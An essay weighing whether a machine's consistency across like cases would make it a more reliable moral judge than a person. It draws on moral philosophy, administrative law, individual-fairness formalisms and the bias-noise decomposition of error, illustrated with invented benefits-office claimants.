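# Consistency across cases as a criterion of reliable moral judgment

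## The argument that a consistent machine could judge better

The idea that like cases deserve like treatment is one of the oldest in ethics and law. Cases are alike when they do not differ in any morally relevant respect. People often break this principle, mostly without noticing, and over the past decade some psychologists, lawyers and philosophers have argued that a computer program could follow it better than people do. Some go further and conclude that such a program could be a more reliable judge than a person. Here, a "judge" is anyone or anything that reaches verdicts, in or out of a courtroom, and a "verdict" is a judgment on a case, such as permissible or wrong, or a length of sentence.

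In a simple example, a benefits office enters the wrong earnings figure for two claimants, Marta and Joseph, and overpays each of them $2,400. Neither could easily have spotted the error, and both have spent the money on rent and food by the time the office asks for it back. Both ask the office to waive repayment. An official reads Marta's letter on a Tuesday morning and waives the debt. A different official reads Joseph's late on a Friday, after four weak requests in a row, and refuses. Nothing about Joseph's situation explains the difference. Whatever the right answer is, at least one decision is wrong, unless the reasons for and against waiving repayment are so evenly balanced that either answer would be acceptable.

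Marta and Joseph are invented, but the setting is real. In the United States, the Social Security Administration may waive repayment of an overpayment if the claimant was not at fault and recovering the money would defeat the purpose of the governing Act or be "against equity and good conscience". *Overpayment Waiver Requests Processed by Field Offices* (2015), by the agency's Office of the Inspector General, covers 833 offices that handled about 176,000 waiver requests under one programme over two years. Together the offices approved 69% of requests, but individual offices' approval rates ranged from 19% to 100%.

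Much of that spread may have causes other than inconsistent judgment. Offices see different claimants, and the agency waives debts of $1,000 or less without further inquiry when the claimant asks and nothing points to fault, so an office with many small debts will have a higher approval rate. Small debts can't explain all of it, though. In the San Francisco region, one office approved 99% of its requests and another 19%, but small-debt waivers made up only 15% and 3% of their requests. Because nobody gave both offices the same file, the figures don't show how much of the gap came from the claimants and how much from the officials.

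### Four things that go by the name of consistency

A judge has repeat stability if he gives the same verdict when shown the same case again. Psychologists call this test-retest reliability. The official who refused to waive Joseph's debt would lack it if the file came back to him by mistake and, having forgotten the case, he waived the debt.

Agreement between judges means that different judges give the same verdict on the same case. Two officials can disagree even though each is perfectly consistent. If one would always waive both debts and the other would always collect them, the outcome depends on which official gets the letter. Officials can also agree without being consistent. If both are generous in the morning and harsh by late afternoon, they will agree whenever someone compares them at the same hour, although each changes their verdict over the course of the day.

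A verdict is invariant if it does not change when only morally irrelevant features of the case or its wording change. An official might give Joseph's letter the same answer every time she reads it, but a different answer if he had written it in better grammar. Testing her only with the identical letter would not reveal this inconsistency.

Coherence is how well verdicts on different cases fit together. Suppose the office overpaid a third claimant, Ines, through the same kind of error, and she relied on the award and gave up a job she can't get back. An official waives Joseph's debt because the mistake was the office's, then collects from Ines. His verdicts are incoherent even though the two cases aren't alike, because Ines's case is stronger on the very ground he gave for waiving Joseph's debt. Every official could repeat this pattern for years, whatever the grammar of the letters. Their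 verdicts would have repeat stability, agreement and invariance, but would still be incoherent. Two officials can also each be coherent and disagree about nearly everything, if one starts from the claimant's innocence and the other from the taxpayer's money.

Researchers can rarely measure these properties cleanly, but *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) separates two of the questions. It reports that most judges decided pairs of similar cases the same way 60% to 80% of the time, while different judges agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. The paired cases were not identical, however, because courts do not assign the same case to two judges. A judge who decided two similar cases differently may therefore have been inconsistent or may have seen a difference between them.

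### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. A reliable moral judge treats like cases alike.
2. People often fail to do so, because of mood, fatigue, the order in which cases arrive or the accident of who judges.
3. A machine could do so more fully.
4. Worse errors, or a worse fit between verdict and case, would not cancel the gain.

Therefore a machine could be the more reliable moral judge.

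Premise 1 is only that reliability requires consistency. An official who refuses every request without reading it treats like cases alike, but nobody would call her reliable. So the first three premises establish only that people have a defect, inconsistency, that a machine could have less of.

Premise 2 combines several failures. Mood and fatigue reduce repeat stability, effects from the order of cases violate invariance, and a verdict that depends on who happens to judge shows a lack of agreement between judges. Fixing one may not fix the others (two well-rested officials can still disagree), so evidence of one failure is not necessarily evidence of another.

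Premise 3 needs the same care. A fixed formula has repeat stability because the same inputs always produce the same output. It also ends disagreement among officials, but only because one formula has replaced them all. Its invariance depends on its inputs. If the office's formula includes the length of the claimant's letter, it will apply that irrelevant factor in every case. The formula's coherence depends on its makers, or on the past decisions they built it from.

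The argument depends mostly on premise 4. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, uses X for the facts of a case available to both person and program, U for the facts unavailable to the program, and ε for random scatter. A human judge uses X and U, weighs both unevenly, and adds ε. In Joseph's case, X is the file, and U might be that he came to the counter and plainly had not understood any of the office's letters. A program that uses only the file removes ε but also loses U. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much U matters and whether tired officials make decent use of it, and we can't determine either from the program's consistency.

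The argument also says "could". It concerns what some machine might do, and no particular system earns the conclusion just by being a machine.

### Who has made the argument

The argument's best-known recent form comes from the psychology of judgment. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), a magazine article for managers, starts from the fact that organisations expect their professionals to treat identical cases similarly. Noise is unwanted scatter among verdicts that should be the same. In a talk the same year, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics, compared people with machines directly: "Algorithms are noise-free. People are not." Kahneman had asked team leaders at a large financial institution how much two of their professionals would differ on the same case. Most guessed 5% to 10%, but the actual difference was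 between 40% and 60%.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, extended the complaint to medicine, sentencing, child protection and other fields. The book is partly a case for machines, but it also argues that people can reduce their own noise with a few simple remedies. If better procedures would get Marta's and Joseph's officials to agree, premise 2 is a reason to reform the office before replacing anyone. In an interview in which Kahneman took part, Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, one speaker says that "mindless consistency actually beats mindful inconsistency". The same speaker calls simple rules far from perfect and their advantage modest, but expects much larger gains from AI. A law review notice, *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes *Noise* for glossing over how AI works.

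Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar among the three, has pressed the case for algorithms furthest. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argued that algorithms eliminate noise and to that extent prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors. He allowed that they can also perpetuate discrimination, through their inputs or through what their makers ask them to predict. Sunstein (2023), in *The Use of Algorithms in Society*, went further, claiming that algorithms are likely to improve accuracy across a wide range of settings because they reduce bias (average error in one direction) as well as noise. This claim is an attempt to supply premise 4. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, replied that the theory largely holds but that avoiding misuse requires more attention to its empirical and technical side. Sunstein's claim is also difficult to extend to ethics, because his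 examples include bail decisions and tests for heart attacks, where the algorithm predicts something that later either happens or doesn't, whereas no later event will reveal whether Joseph ought to have repaid the $2,400.

The philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed a similar machine in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*. Their software would take a person's own moral criteria, gather the facts that bear on them and recommend what to do. They modelled it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary being who knows every non-moral fact, has no stake in the matter, feels no passion about it and judges consistently. They wrote that real people are "suboptimal moral judges" who often fail to stick to principles they consciously hold. The advisor would be consistent in that it would return the same output whenever it had the same criteria, the same facts selected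 as relevant and the same type of request.

Besides this repeat stability, the advisor would help with coherence, because a recommendation that strikes the user as wrong gives her a chance to adjust her principles or her judgments until the two fit, a condition philosophers call reflective equilibrium. It would not bring agreement between judges. If Marta's official enters lenient criteria and Joseph's official enters strict ones, two copies of the same software will recommend opposite verdicts. Giubilini and Savulescu intend this, within limits that a panel of moral experts might set, because they want the software to respect its users' autonomy. Their proposal therefore supports a narrower version of the argument, in which each person applies his or her own standards more consistently.

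*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) also proposes using AI to improve human moral judgment, with kidney allocation as the test case, but the errors it singles out are ignorance, confusion and bias. One can therefore favour machine help in ethics without relying much on the argument from consistency.

Lawyers have had the same hope for at least as long. Ben-Ari and colleagues suggested in 2017 that algorithms would come to handle most commercial disputes and criminal sentencing, sparing the parties from judges affected by emotion, fatigue and mood. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, cites them to support his own point that AI judges might avoid human prejudices, such as favoring good-looking people or lawyers who are friends of the judge. He adds that "it would be foolish to replace prejudice with incompetence", which is the worry behind premise 4. He therefore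 proposes a contest between the program and human judges. If a panel of evaluators finds the program's written opinions persuasive at least as often as the human judges' opinions, the legal system should in principle accept it as a judge. However, the contest does not test for consistency. A program could write a persuasive opinion waiving Marta's debt and an equally persuasive one collecting Joseph's, and a panel reading one opinion at a time might find both persuasive.

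*The Judge Variable* (2025) describes a "prevailing narrative" among researchers who train programs to predict court decisions, in which AI is a tool for making courts more consistent and narrowing disparities. It also describes a project that used AI to measure disparities in sentencing rather than to replace judges. The researchers trained a separate model on past criminal cases from each Chinese province, gave all the models the same test cases, and used the average difference in predicted sentences to measure how unevenly the provinces punish.

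Most of this writing was about fixed formulas or imagined future systems, which are different in kind from language models. The National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) contrasts the promise of "impeccably consistent" machines with tests in which leading models of that year drew different legal conclusions from identical prompts. The matter is unsettled, but Suttle (2026) reports in *Judge Dread?* that the American Arbitration Association has already launched a service in which the AI leads and a human reviews and validates its output.

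### A modest conclusion and a strong one

Premises 1 to 3 support the conclusion that a machine would judge more evenly. The conclusion that it would be the better judge overall also needs premise 4. A person can accept the first conclusion and deny the second, but writers on the subject move from one to the other too easily.

*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) states the modest view precisely. It proposes that AI's advantage is "procedural rather than substantive": once people have agreed on a rule, such as a ban on forced labour, the AI enforces it more impartially and consistently than conflicted humans would, without deciding whether forced labour is wrong. In the benefits office, the legislature and the agency would decide what excuses a debt, and the machine would apply their decision to Marta and Joseph alike.

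Eric Posner, a law professor at Chicago, accepts something like the modest conclusion but doubts the strong one. In *Judge AI* (2025), he and his co-author Saran gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment on 31 US federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy for the defendant did not, the opposite of what happened with the judges. In an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he added that AI models had applied the rules on which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute with complete consistency and no mistakes, while human judges had varied and sometimes erred. He did not conclude that the models judged better. He observed that law students also apply the law in that rigid way, and asked whether people would want them to be judges.

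*AI Moral Enhancement*, a reply to Giubilini and Savulescu, gives a moral reason for the doubt. It argues that consistency is a formal value and that "it can be good not to be consistent", or at least not inflexibly so. Killing in self-defence, for example, breaks the rule against killing yet calls for a different verdict from killing for gain. However, the two killings differ in a morally relevant respect, so they are not like cases, and a judge who separates them still follows premise 1. The example instead undermines the assumption that a machine treats like cases alike whenever it applies a short rule evenly.

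The strong conclusion is harder still to defend for courts. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, describes accuracy and efficiency as the two guiding aims of civil procedure and says that American law almost always ranks accuracy first. By that standard, a court that became more consistent but less accurate would be worse.

### Why evidence from courts comes into it

Much of the evidence on how evenly people judge comes from courts and public agencies, because they keep records, while private moral judgments mostly go unrecorded. Some courts also assign cases at random, so researchers can compare judges without worrying that one of them got harder cases. This evidence is about legal judgments, which can differ from moral ones. A judge can apply an unjust statute correctly, and someone asking what Joseph morally owes is not bound by the agency's regulations.

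The data are useful even where nobody knows the right answer. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare the situation to looking at a shooting target from behind, where the bull's-eye is hidden but the spread of the holes is visible. The comparison suits ethics fairly well, since people disagree about the right answers to moral questions and some philosophers doubt that there are any. If trained judges' decisions still vary despite statutes and appeal courts, it is reasonable to suspect that the judgments of people without those aids vary too. This is an inference by analogy and needs checking against studies of moral judgment itself.

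Some legal tests also have moral content. Under the Social Security Administration's *Against equity and good conscience; defined*, the agency should not recover an overpayment from someone who gave up a valuable right in reliance on it. In one example, which is close to Ines's case, a man resigns from his job after an award that the agency made in error, and cannot get the job back. But the same regulation says the person's financial circumstances are "not material" to that finding (ability to repay enters elsewhere in the waiver decision). The law can therefore treat a comfortable claimant and a nearly destitute one alike for this purpose, though most people would see a large moral difference between them. An official who treated them differently for that reason would make the verdicts in a study of legal decisions less consistent, even if that official were the best moral judge in the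 office.

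## What makes two cases alike

Premise 1, that a reliable moral judge treats like cases alike, goes back at least to Aristotle. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes a just distribution as a proportion with at least four terms, two people and two shares. If one person merits twice as much as the other, her share should be twice as large. Quarrels start, he says, when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. He adds that everyone accepts that shares should follow merit, but people disagree about what merit is. Democrats take it to be free birth, oligarchs wealth, and aristocrats virtue.

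In "Justice and Morality", the eighth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart states the leading precept of justice as "Treat like cases alike", to which he adds "and treat different cases differently". Any two people are alike in some respects and different in others, so the precept is "an empty form" until someone says which respects count. A law against murder can treat red-haired murderers like the rest without being unjust, but it would be unjust if it treated the insane like the sane. Hart concludes that justice has a constant part, the precept, and a varying part, the criterion for deciding which cases are alike. He compares justice to the word "tall", whose standard depends on what is being described, since a tall child may be no taller than a short man.

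When an official applies a law, the law itself determines which cases are alike. Even an unjust law can therefore be justly administered in Hart's sense, if officials punish only those who really broke it, and only after a fair trial. (This leaves aside equity, the correction of a general rule that goes wrong in a particular case.) Someone who asks whether the law is just can't use the law as the criterion. The law's purpose sometimes helps, since need is plainly relevant if a law exists to relieve poverty. But people with different moral outlooks will often disagree about which similarities and differences are relevant, and the precept to treat like cases alike can't settle their disagreement.

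### How little logic demands

Moral philosophers have a related idea, supervenience, which holds that two things cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. R. M. Hare, who made the idea prominent, illustrated it with Saint Francis in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He argued that we cannot call Francis a good man and also hold that another man, who behaved in exactly the same way in exactly the same circumstances, differed from him only in not being good.

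Supervenience gives premise 1 some support. If two cases match in every non-moral respect, the same verdict is correct for both, so a judge who is always right will never judge them differently. But no two real cases match in every respect. Marta and Joseph, the two overpaid claimants, have different names, landlords and handwriting, and supervenience alone doesn't rule out any of these differences as morally relevant.

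Under Hare's slightly stricter principle of universalizability, someone who judges that Joseph ought to repay is committed to the same judgment about anyone whose situation has the same general features, including himself if he were in Joseph's place. This rules out "because he is Joseph" as a reason, but it allows "because his surname has seven letters", which describes a general feature that anyone might have. Hare relied on the fact that few people would accept such a rule once they imagined it applied to themselves, but an official who did accept it would be perverse, not inconsistent.

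A person can also escape the charge of inconsistency by adding conditions. Bennett, in *Moral Argument*, imagines someone who holds that all actions of kind A are wrong. When an opponent finds an A action that this person does not think wrong, he replies that he misstated his principle and meant actions that are both A and B. The official who refused Joseph can do the same when someone shows him Marta's file, by saying that his principle covers only claimants who rent from private landlords. To object, we have to make the moral claim that landlords are irrelevant to the debt.

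### Captain Vere

Peter Winch thought that even universalizability was too strong a requirement for some moral judgments. His example in "The Universalizability of Moral Judgments" (1965) comes from Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, set on a British warship. An officer falsely accuses the sailor Billy Budd of plotting mutiny. Budd's stammer stops him from answering, so he strikes the officer and kills him. The penalty is death. Captain Vere believes that Budd is innocent before God, but he presses the court-martial to convict, and Budd hangs. Winch concluded that, on the same facts, he could not have condemned Budd himself, but he did not conclude that Vere had acted wrongly.

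*A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability*, which defends Winch, notes that many philosophers would insist that at least one of the two was mistaken, probably because he misperceived the situation. As an essay in The Montreal Review explains, Winch denied this only for certain first-person judgments, in which someone decides what he himself must do.

One reply is to count the judge's character among the facts. Vere and Winch are different men, so on this view their situations were not alike and universalizability survives. But likeness then depends partly on what a particular person can bring himself to do, which nobody else can easily check. Lilian Alweiss argues in *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003) that Winch's examples don't prove his point, because they show only that people face dilemmas where moral theory provides no answer. Leo Zaibert's *Figuring Things Out, Morally Speaking* (2021) concludes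 that the like-cases principle survives the challenge, though its victory is qualified.

Vere was acting as an official, so we can't dismiss the example as a matter of private conscience. If Winch is right, two officials could reach opposite verdicts on Joseph's debt without either being wrong, and their disagreement would not be noise. That still wouldn't excuse an official whose answer depends on the day of the week. Joseph could also fairly object to Winch's view that whether he owes the money shouldn't depend on what the official can live with.

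### Is the comparison idle?

The law professor Peter Westen argued in "The Empty Idea of Equality" (1982) that Hart's precept adds nothing even after someone supplies a criterion of likeness. Suppose Joseph's lawyer says that the office must treat him as it treated Marta. She has to show that the two are alike in the respects that matter, for example that neither was at fault and both spent the money on necessities, and that people in that position should get a waiver. Once she has shown both, Joseph is entitled to a waiver whether or not Marta exists. Westen concluded that equality is empty without outside values and superfluous with them. He also thought that talk of equality causes confusion and that lawyers should give it up. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, complains that the precept still persists and that it often keeps people from seeing that they need a criterion.

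Burton, in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, replied that Westen's method would show legal rules to be empty as well. Once someone has worked out what a claimant deserves and why, a rule that faultless claimants get waivers also adds nothing, yet few people would abolish rules for that reason. *In Defense of Equality* makes the simpler objection that Westen proves only that equality is insufficient by itself. It adds that only the concept of equality implies that treating people differently matters at all.

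Joseph may not realize that refusing him was a mistake until he hears about Marta. The comparison is therefore useful as evidence of error, even if Westen is right that it adds nothing to what Joseph deserves.

Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, object to the maxim for the opposite reason. They formalize it and derive two well-known theories from it, one of them Aristotle's principle of proportion. They argue that the maxim is therefore not vacuous, but that it settles far more cases than most people would want, and in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would reject.

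### The wrongly granted waiver

If treating like cases alike matters in itself, it should be a reason for a verdict even when there is no other reason. The legal scholar David Strauss raised the issue in the title of a working paper, *Must Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* (2002). In *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, Marmor (2004) answered that the principle makes a difference only where other reasons leave the result open. Suppose any sentence from 8 to 12 years would suit an armed robbery. One robber gets 10 years and another, whose crime was the same in every relevant respect, gets 12. The second robber can object only that the first got 10 years, because 12 is not too harsh in itself.

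Marmor gives two reasons in favour of that complaint. Uniform sentences reassure people that prejudice played no part, and they let people predict what courts will do. He thinks both reasons are easily outweighed. Published reasons and appeals may dispel suspicion better, and a prejudiced judge can nearly always find some way to distinguish two cases. Robbers also don't need to know their exact sentence in advance. Where a court has to choose between values that can't be ranked on a common scale, it may even learn from the effects of different decisions. Marmor does allow that taxes should be predictable, because people plan around them. A benefit overpayment is more like a tax bill than a prison sentence in that respect, so Joseph's complaint would have some force even if either decision in his case would have been proper.

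A case where the earlier verdict was wrong is a harder test of consistency. Suppose another claimant, Paul, saw that his payment was $2,400 too high, told nobody and spent the extra money. An official misread his file and waived the debt. Rosa did exactly what Paul did and now asks for a waiver too.

Perry (2023), in *Consistency in Administrative Law*, considers three principles. Under the strong principle, the earlier treatment is a decisive reason to repeat it, so Rosa must get her waiver. Under the moderate principle, it is a reason that other reasons can outweigh. Perry rejects both, citing a real case in which English courts had imprisoned two innocent men, Jim Robinson and Vincent Hickey, for the same murder. Robinson's imprisonment was not even a slight reason to imprison Hickey. Perry accepts only a weak principle: if the earlier treatment was correct, fairness is a reason to repeat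 it. Paul's waiver was not correct, so under this principle it is no reason to give Rosa one.

Although Rosa is asking for a repeated favour, granting it would also repeat an injury, because the public pays for it. The UK Supreme Court's *R v The Competition and Markets Authority* (2018) concerned several firms that had settled with the competition regulator over alleged price-fixing in tobacco. The regulator had mistakenly assured one retailer that it would benefit if other firms won their appeals. When they did, the regulator repaid the retailer's penalty of about £2.7 million. Two other firms that had settled wanted the same. The Court of Appeal agreed with them, but the Supreme Court unanimously did not, and Lord Carnwath wrote that consistency is "generally desirable" but not an absolute rule. The decision only partly supports refusing Rosa, because the favoured retailer had relied on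 its assurance and the other firms had received none, while Rosa and Paul do not differ in that way.

Perry still gives consistency a role when officials are uncertain. After Robinson and Hickey went free, one assessor cut Robinson's compensation by 10% because of his criminal record, and another cut Hickey's by 25%, though Hickey's record was no worse. The courts let both figures stand. Perry argues, tentatively, that they should have held the 25% deduction unlawful. If the two assessors were equally likely to be right, the second had the same chance of making a correct award whether he followed the first or trusted his own view. But if the first was right, following him would also have made the treatment fair. An official should therefore follow an earlier decision on a like case unless he is more likely than his predecessor to be right.

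On this argument, Rosa's claim depends on how Paul got his waiver. If the first official simply misread the file, a second who has read it properly is more likely to be right and should refuse her. If both read it properly but disagree about whether keeping quiet counts as fault, and neither is the better judge of that, Rosa should get the waiver. A follower of Westen would deny that treating the two alike adds any fairness beyond the correctness of each award. Peters quotes Hobbes in *Foolish Consistency*: "No mans error becomes his own Law". Neither Perry nor Westen would give a machine any credit for repeating a verdict known to be wrong.

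### A measure of likeness

A program can't treat like cases alike until someone has turned likeness into something it can compute. The best-known proposal is "Fairness Through Awareness" (2012), by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues. Their condition, now usually called individual fairness, is that for every pair of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here M is the program, and M(x) is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible verdicts on x. D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how different the two people are for the purposes of the decision. In the benefits office, D can be the difference between two claimants' chances of a waiver. If d is 0.1 for Marta and Joseph, and Marta has a 90% chance, Joseph's chance must be at least 80%.

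The condition uses probabilities because a program that answers only yes or no cannot always meet it. If eleven claimants form a line, each 0.1 away from the next, and the first plainly deserves a waiver while the last plainly does not, such a program has to switch its answer somewhere along the line. At that point the verdicts differ by 1 while the cases differ by 0.1. To meet the condition, the program must lower the chance of a waiver gradually, so a claimant in the middle has roughly an even chance. Two identical claimants would then have equal chances but might get opposite verdicts. If the program drew afresh each time, it would also lack repeat stability.

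A program that refuses everyone meets the condition, which is why Dwork and her colleagues combine it with the aim of making good decisions. The condition also limits the gap between two claimants' chances without specifying who should have the better chance. If two claimants are 0.4 apart, the program may give the one with the weaker claim a chance 40 percentage points higher. The inequality therefore covers "treat like cases alike" but leaves out the clause that Hart added, "treat different cases differently."

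Choosing d requires most of the moral judgment. Suppose we change one fact about Joseph at a time. If only his surname changes, nearly everyone would set the distance at 0. Deleting surnames from the files won't guarantee this result, because an address may reveal much of the same information. Now suppose he was seriously ill when the money arrived. An official who thinks that only fault matters, and who already considers Joseph faultless, would again say 0. One who thinks hardship matters too might say 0.4. The two officials disagree about what excuses a debt, and neither has made a measurement error.

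The effect of prompt reporting is harder to judge. Suppose Joseph had noticed the error, reported it the same day, and spent the money when the office failed to reply. His report shows honesty, but it also shows he knew that the money might not be his. Officials could agree that this case differs greatly from the original and still disagree about which Joseph has the stronger claim. The report might even count for him in one setting and against him in another. Particularists, who doubt that moral judgment depends on general principles, think many reasons can vary in this way.

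Dwork and her colleagues took the distance measure d as given for each task. They suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and wanted it open to public debate. If the machine only applies rules that people have already agreed, the law supplies part of the measure. For example, the Social Security Administration's definition of "against equity and good conscience" in effect puts a rich and a poor claimant at distance 0. If the machine is to be the better moral judge, someone has to defend the measure itself. Programmers could instead estimate d from the office's old files, but then two claimants would count as alike because past officials, some of them tired, had tended to treat such claimants the same way.

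## Noise, bias and the difference between consistency and accuracy

A machine that consistently applies a poor measure of similarity between cases will make consistent errors. Calculation can partly settle whether these are better or worse than people's inconsistent errors.

Suppose the fair sentence for a certain burglary is 24 months, and several judges each sentence the burglar on paper. A judge's error e is his sentence minus 24. The average of these errors is the bias, b. Subtracting the bias from each error leaves a remainder, n, which is positive for the harsher judges and negative for the milder ones. Now square the errors and average them:

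mean of e² = mean of (b + n)² = b² + 2b × (mean of n) + mean of n².

The remainders average zero, because b is already the average of the errors, so the middle term drops out. The last term is the variance of the sentences, or the square of their standard deviation. If "noise" stands for the standard deviation, then

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

*Book review* (Hai-Jew, 2023) recounts that Carl Friedrich Gauss introduced squared error in the late 1700s as a way of combining measurements. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that the squared-error equation is "completely trivial" but extremely important, because everyone already accepts that bias is a big problem and the equation treats noise as equally important.

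Suppose the correct sentence is 24 months, and the judges' sentences average 24 months with a standard deviation of 10. The judges have no bias and a mean squared error of 100. A machine that always gives 30 months has a bias of 6 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 36 and it is more accurate than the judges. A machine that always gives 36 months is equally consistent, but its error is 144. A perfectly consistent machine is more accurate than unbiased but noisy judges only if its bias is smaller than their standard deviation, which here means a sentence between 14 and 34 months. If the judges are also biased, the machine is more accurate whenever its squared bias is less than the sum of their squared bias and squared noise.

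*Signal failure*, a 2021 review in Prospect, asks how it can be better for everyone to converge on a wrong answer than to keep a spread that probably includes the right one. It can be better when errors are squared, because squaring gives large errors far more weight than small ones, so a judge who is 30 months out counts as much as nine who are 10 months out. If the judges' sentences follow a bell curve, a machine that gives every defendant 34 months only ties with them on squared error, yet about 68% of defendants would get a fairer sentence from a human. The machine ties because it spares the rest the worst sentences.

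Many moral verdicts are yes or no, and making these more consistent can make them less accurate. Suppose the office should refuse to waive the debt of Rosa, who knowingly kept her overpayment, but seven in ten officials would waive it. Officials would then decide her case wrongly 70% of the time, and a machine that always follows the majority would decide it wrongly every time. Judges can make criminal sentences consistent without changing the bias by all moving to the average, but yes-or-no verdicts have no average to move to, so removing the scatter also changes the bias.

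### Level, pattern and occasion

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three kinds, which a small table of sentences in months can illustrate.

| | Burglary | Fraud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Adams | 34 | 22 | 28 |
| Judge Brown | 14 | 18 | 16 |
| Fair sentence | 24 | 20 | 22 |

Adams is harsher overall. His average sentence is 6 months above the overall average of 22, and Brown's is 6 months below it. This difference is level noise. The judges also rank the cases differently: Adams thinks the burglary is worse, and Brown thinks the fraud is. From Adams's general harshness, we would expect him to give 30 months for the burglary and 26 for the fraud, but he gives 4 more for the burglary and 4 fewer for the fraud. Brown departs from his own expected sentences by the same amounts in the opposite directions. These departures are pattern noise. As *Precision in the Face of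 Noise* explains, the squares of level noise and pattern noise add up to the square of the total, which the book calls system noise. Here that is 36 + 16 = 52, which is also the average of the squares of the four errors (10, 2, −10 and −2).

Occasion noise, which the book counts as part of pattern noise, is the variation in one judge from day to day. If Adams saw the burglary file again next month and gave 31, some of his extra severity was due to chance on the day. Only a repeat judgment would reveal this. Occasion noise is therefore a lack of repeat stability, while level noise and the stable part of pattern noise are disagreement between judges. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* reports that, according to the book, pattern noise is usually larger than level noise and mostly stable.

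Published figures for pattern noise need some care, because researchers don't all calculate it the same way. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, had people label everyday statements as plausible or implausible, and found noise even there. But one of their formulas measures the spread of the average labels across statements. If everyone agrees that 60 out of 100 statements are plausible and 40 are not, it still gives 0.49. Kejriwal and colleagues point this out and propose a second formula.

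### What a single machine removes

One fixed formula in place of Adams and Brown would remove all three kinds of noise. But suppose the formula copies Adams exactly. It will be 10 months too harsh on the burglary and 2 on the fraud, so its mean squared error is (100 + 4) ÷ 2 = 52, the same as before. All the noise has gone and none of the error has. Sunstein's claim that algorithms reduce errors to the extent that they eliminate noise is therefore true only if the bias doesn't grow in the process. *Shutting Out Noise* makes a similar objection about programs that learn from past decisions, and asks which judges' sentences such a program should treat as ideal. (A formula that averaged Adams and Brown would be exactly right here, but only because the example gives them opposite errors.)

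A language model may also have some occasion noise. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier tests in which models repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at 1. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this run-to-run noise usually persists in practice, though averaging several answers reduces it.

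In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony says a machine will keep making the same judgments "so long as the algorithm doesn't change". That condition matters because developers replace their models often, and even training twice on the same data can produce two different models. A claim that arrives the day after an update may therefore be decided differently than it would have been the day before.

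### Reliability as a ceiling

So far consistency has looked like something a judge can trade against accuracy. There is also a limit on how accurate an inconsistent judge can be. Write each verdict as x = s + n, where s is the judge's own long-run average for the case and n is the scatter around it. Psychologists define the reliability of the verdicts as the share of their variance that comes from s:

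r = variance of s ÷ variance of x.

If the scatter has nothing to do with the right answer t, it can only dilute the correlation between verdicts and right answers:

correlation of x with t = (correlation of s with t) × √r.

A correlation can't exceed 1, so the left-hand side can't exceed √r. *Validity and Reliability* gives this as a general rule of measurement. For instance, if the reliability is 0.66, the correlation with the truth can be at most about 0.81.

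A judge's long-run average may be right in every case while his sentences vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 months. If the fair sentences in his court have a standard deviation of 14 months, his reliability is 14² ÷ (14² + 10²), or 0.66, and his sentences correlate with the fair ones at 0.81. Nothing is wrong with his values, but the daily variation alone keeps his sentences well short of a perfect correlation with the fair ones. This is the best statistical support for premise 1, that a reliable moral judge treats like cases alike.

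The ceiling depends on the cases as well as the judge. If the same judge moved to a court that hears only minor offences, where fair sentences have a standard deviation of 5 months, his reliability would fall to 0.20 and his ceiling to 0.45, even though his sentences would scatter no more than before. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found the same effect in a simulation of a program marking short answers. With the error rate fixed at 4.72%, a common reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how varied the answers were.

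The coefficient of internal consistency measures how closely the items on a marking checklist correlate with one another, not whether repeated marking gives the same scores. Using it to estimate the highest possible correlation between a marker's scores and the correct ones would therefore give a false ceiling. For a real language model the coefficient was 0.52, which would cap that correlation at 0.72, its square root, yet the model's total scores correlated with the correct ones at 0.92. An error-free set of marks also had a coefficient of 0.52, so a value that low need not reflect marking errors.

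Consistency does not guarantee accuracy. A stopped clock gives the same reading every time, but that reading is unrelated to the actual time. Its reliability coefficient, r, is undefined because its readings have no variance, but a clock that is always ten minutes fast has a reliability of 1. A perfect correlation with the truth does not guarantee accuracy either. If a machine adds 12 months to every fair sentence, its sentences correlate perfectly with the fair ones but have a mean squared error of 144.

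The usual name for s, "true score", is misleading because s can include a constant error. A textbook chapter from the Personality Project describes hypothetical students who toss a coin before giving their age, adding a year for heads and subtracting one for tails. Over many rounds, each student's average approaches his real age. If the coin had two heads, the average would be a year too high, but it would still be the "true score".

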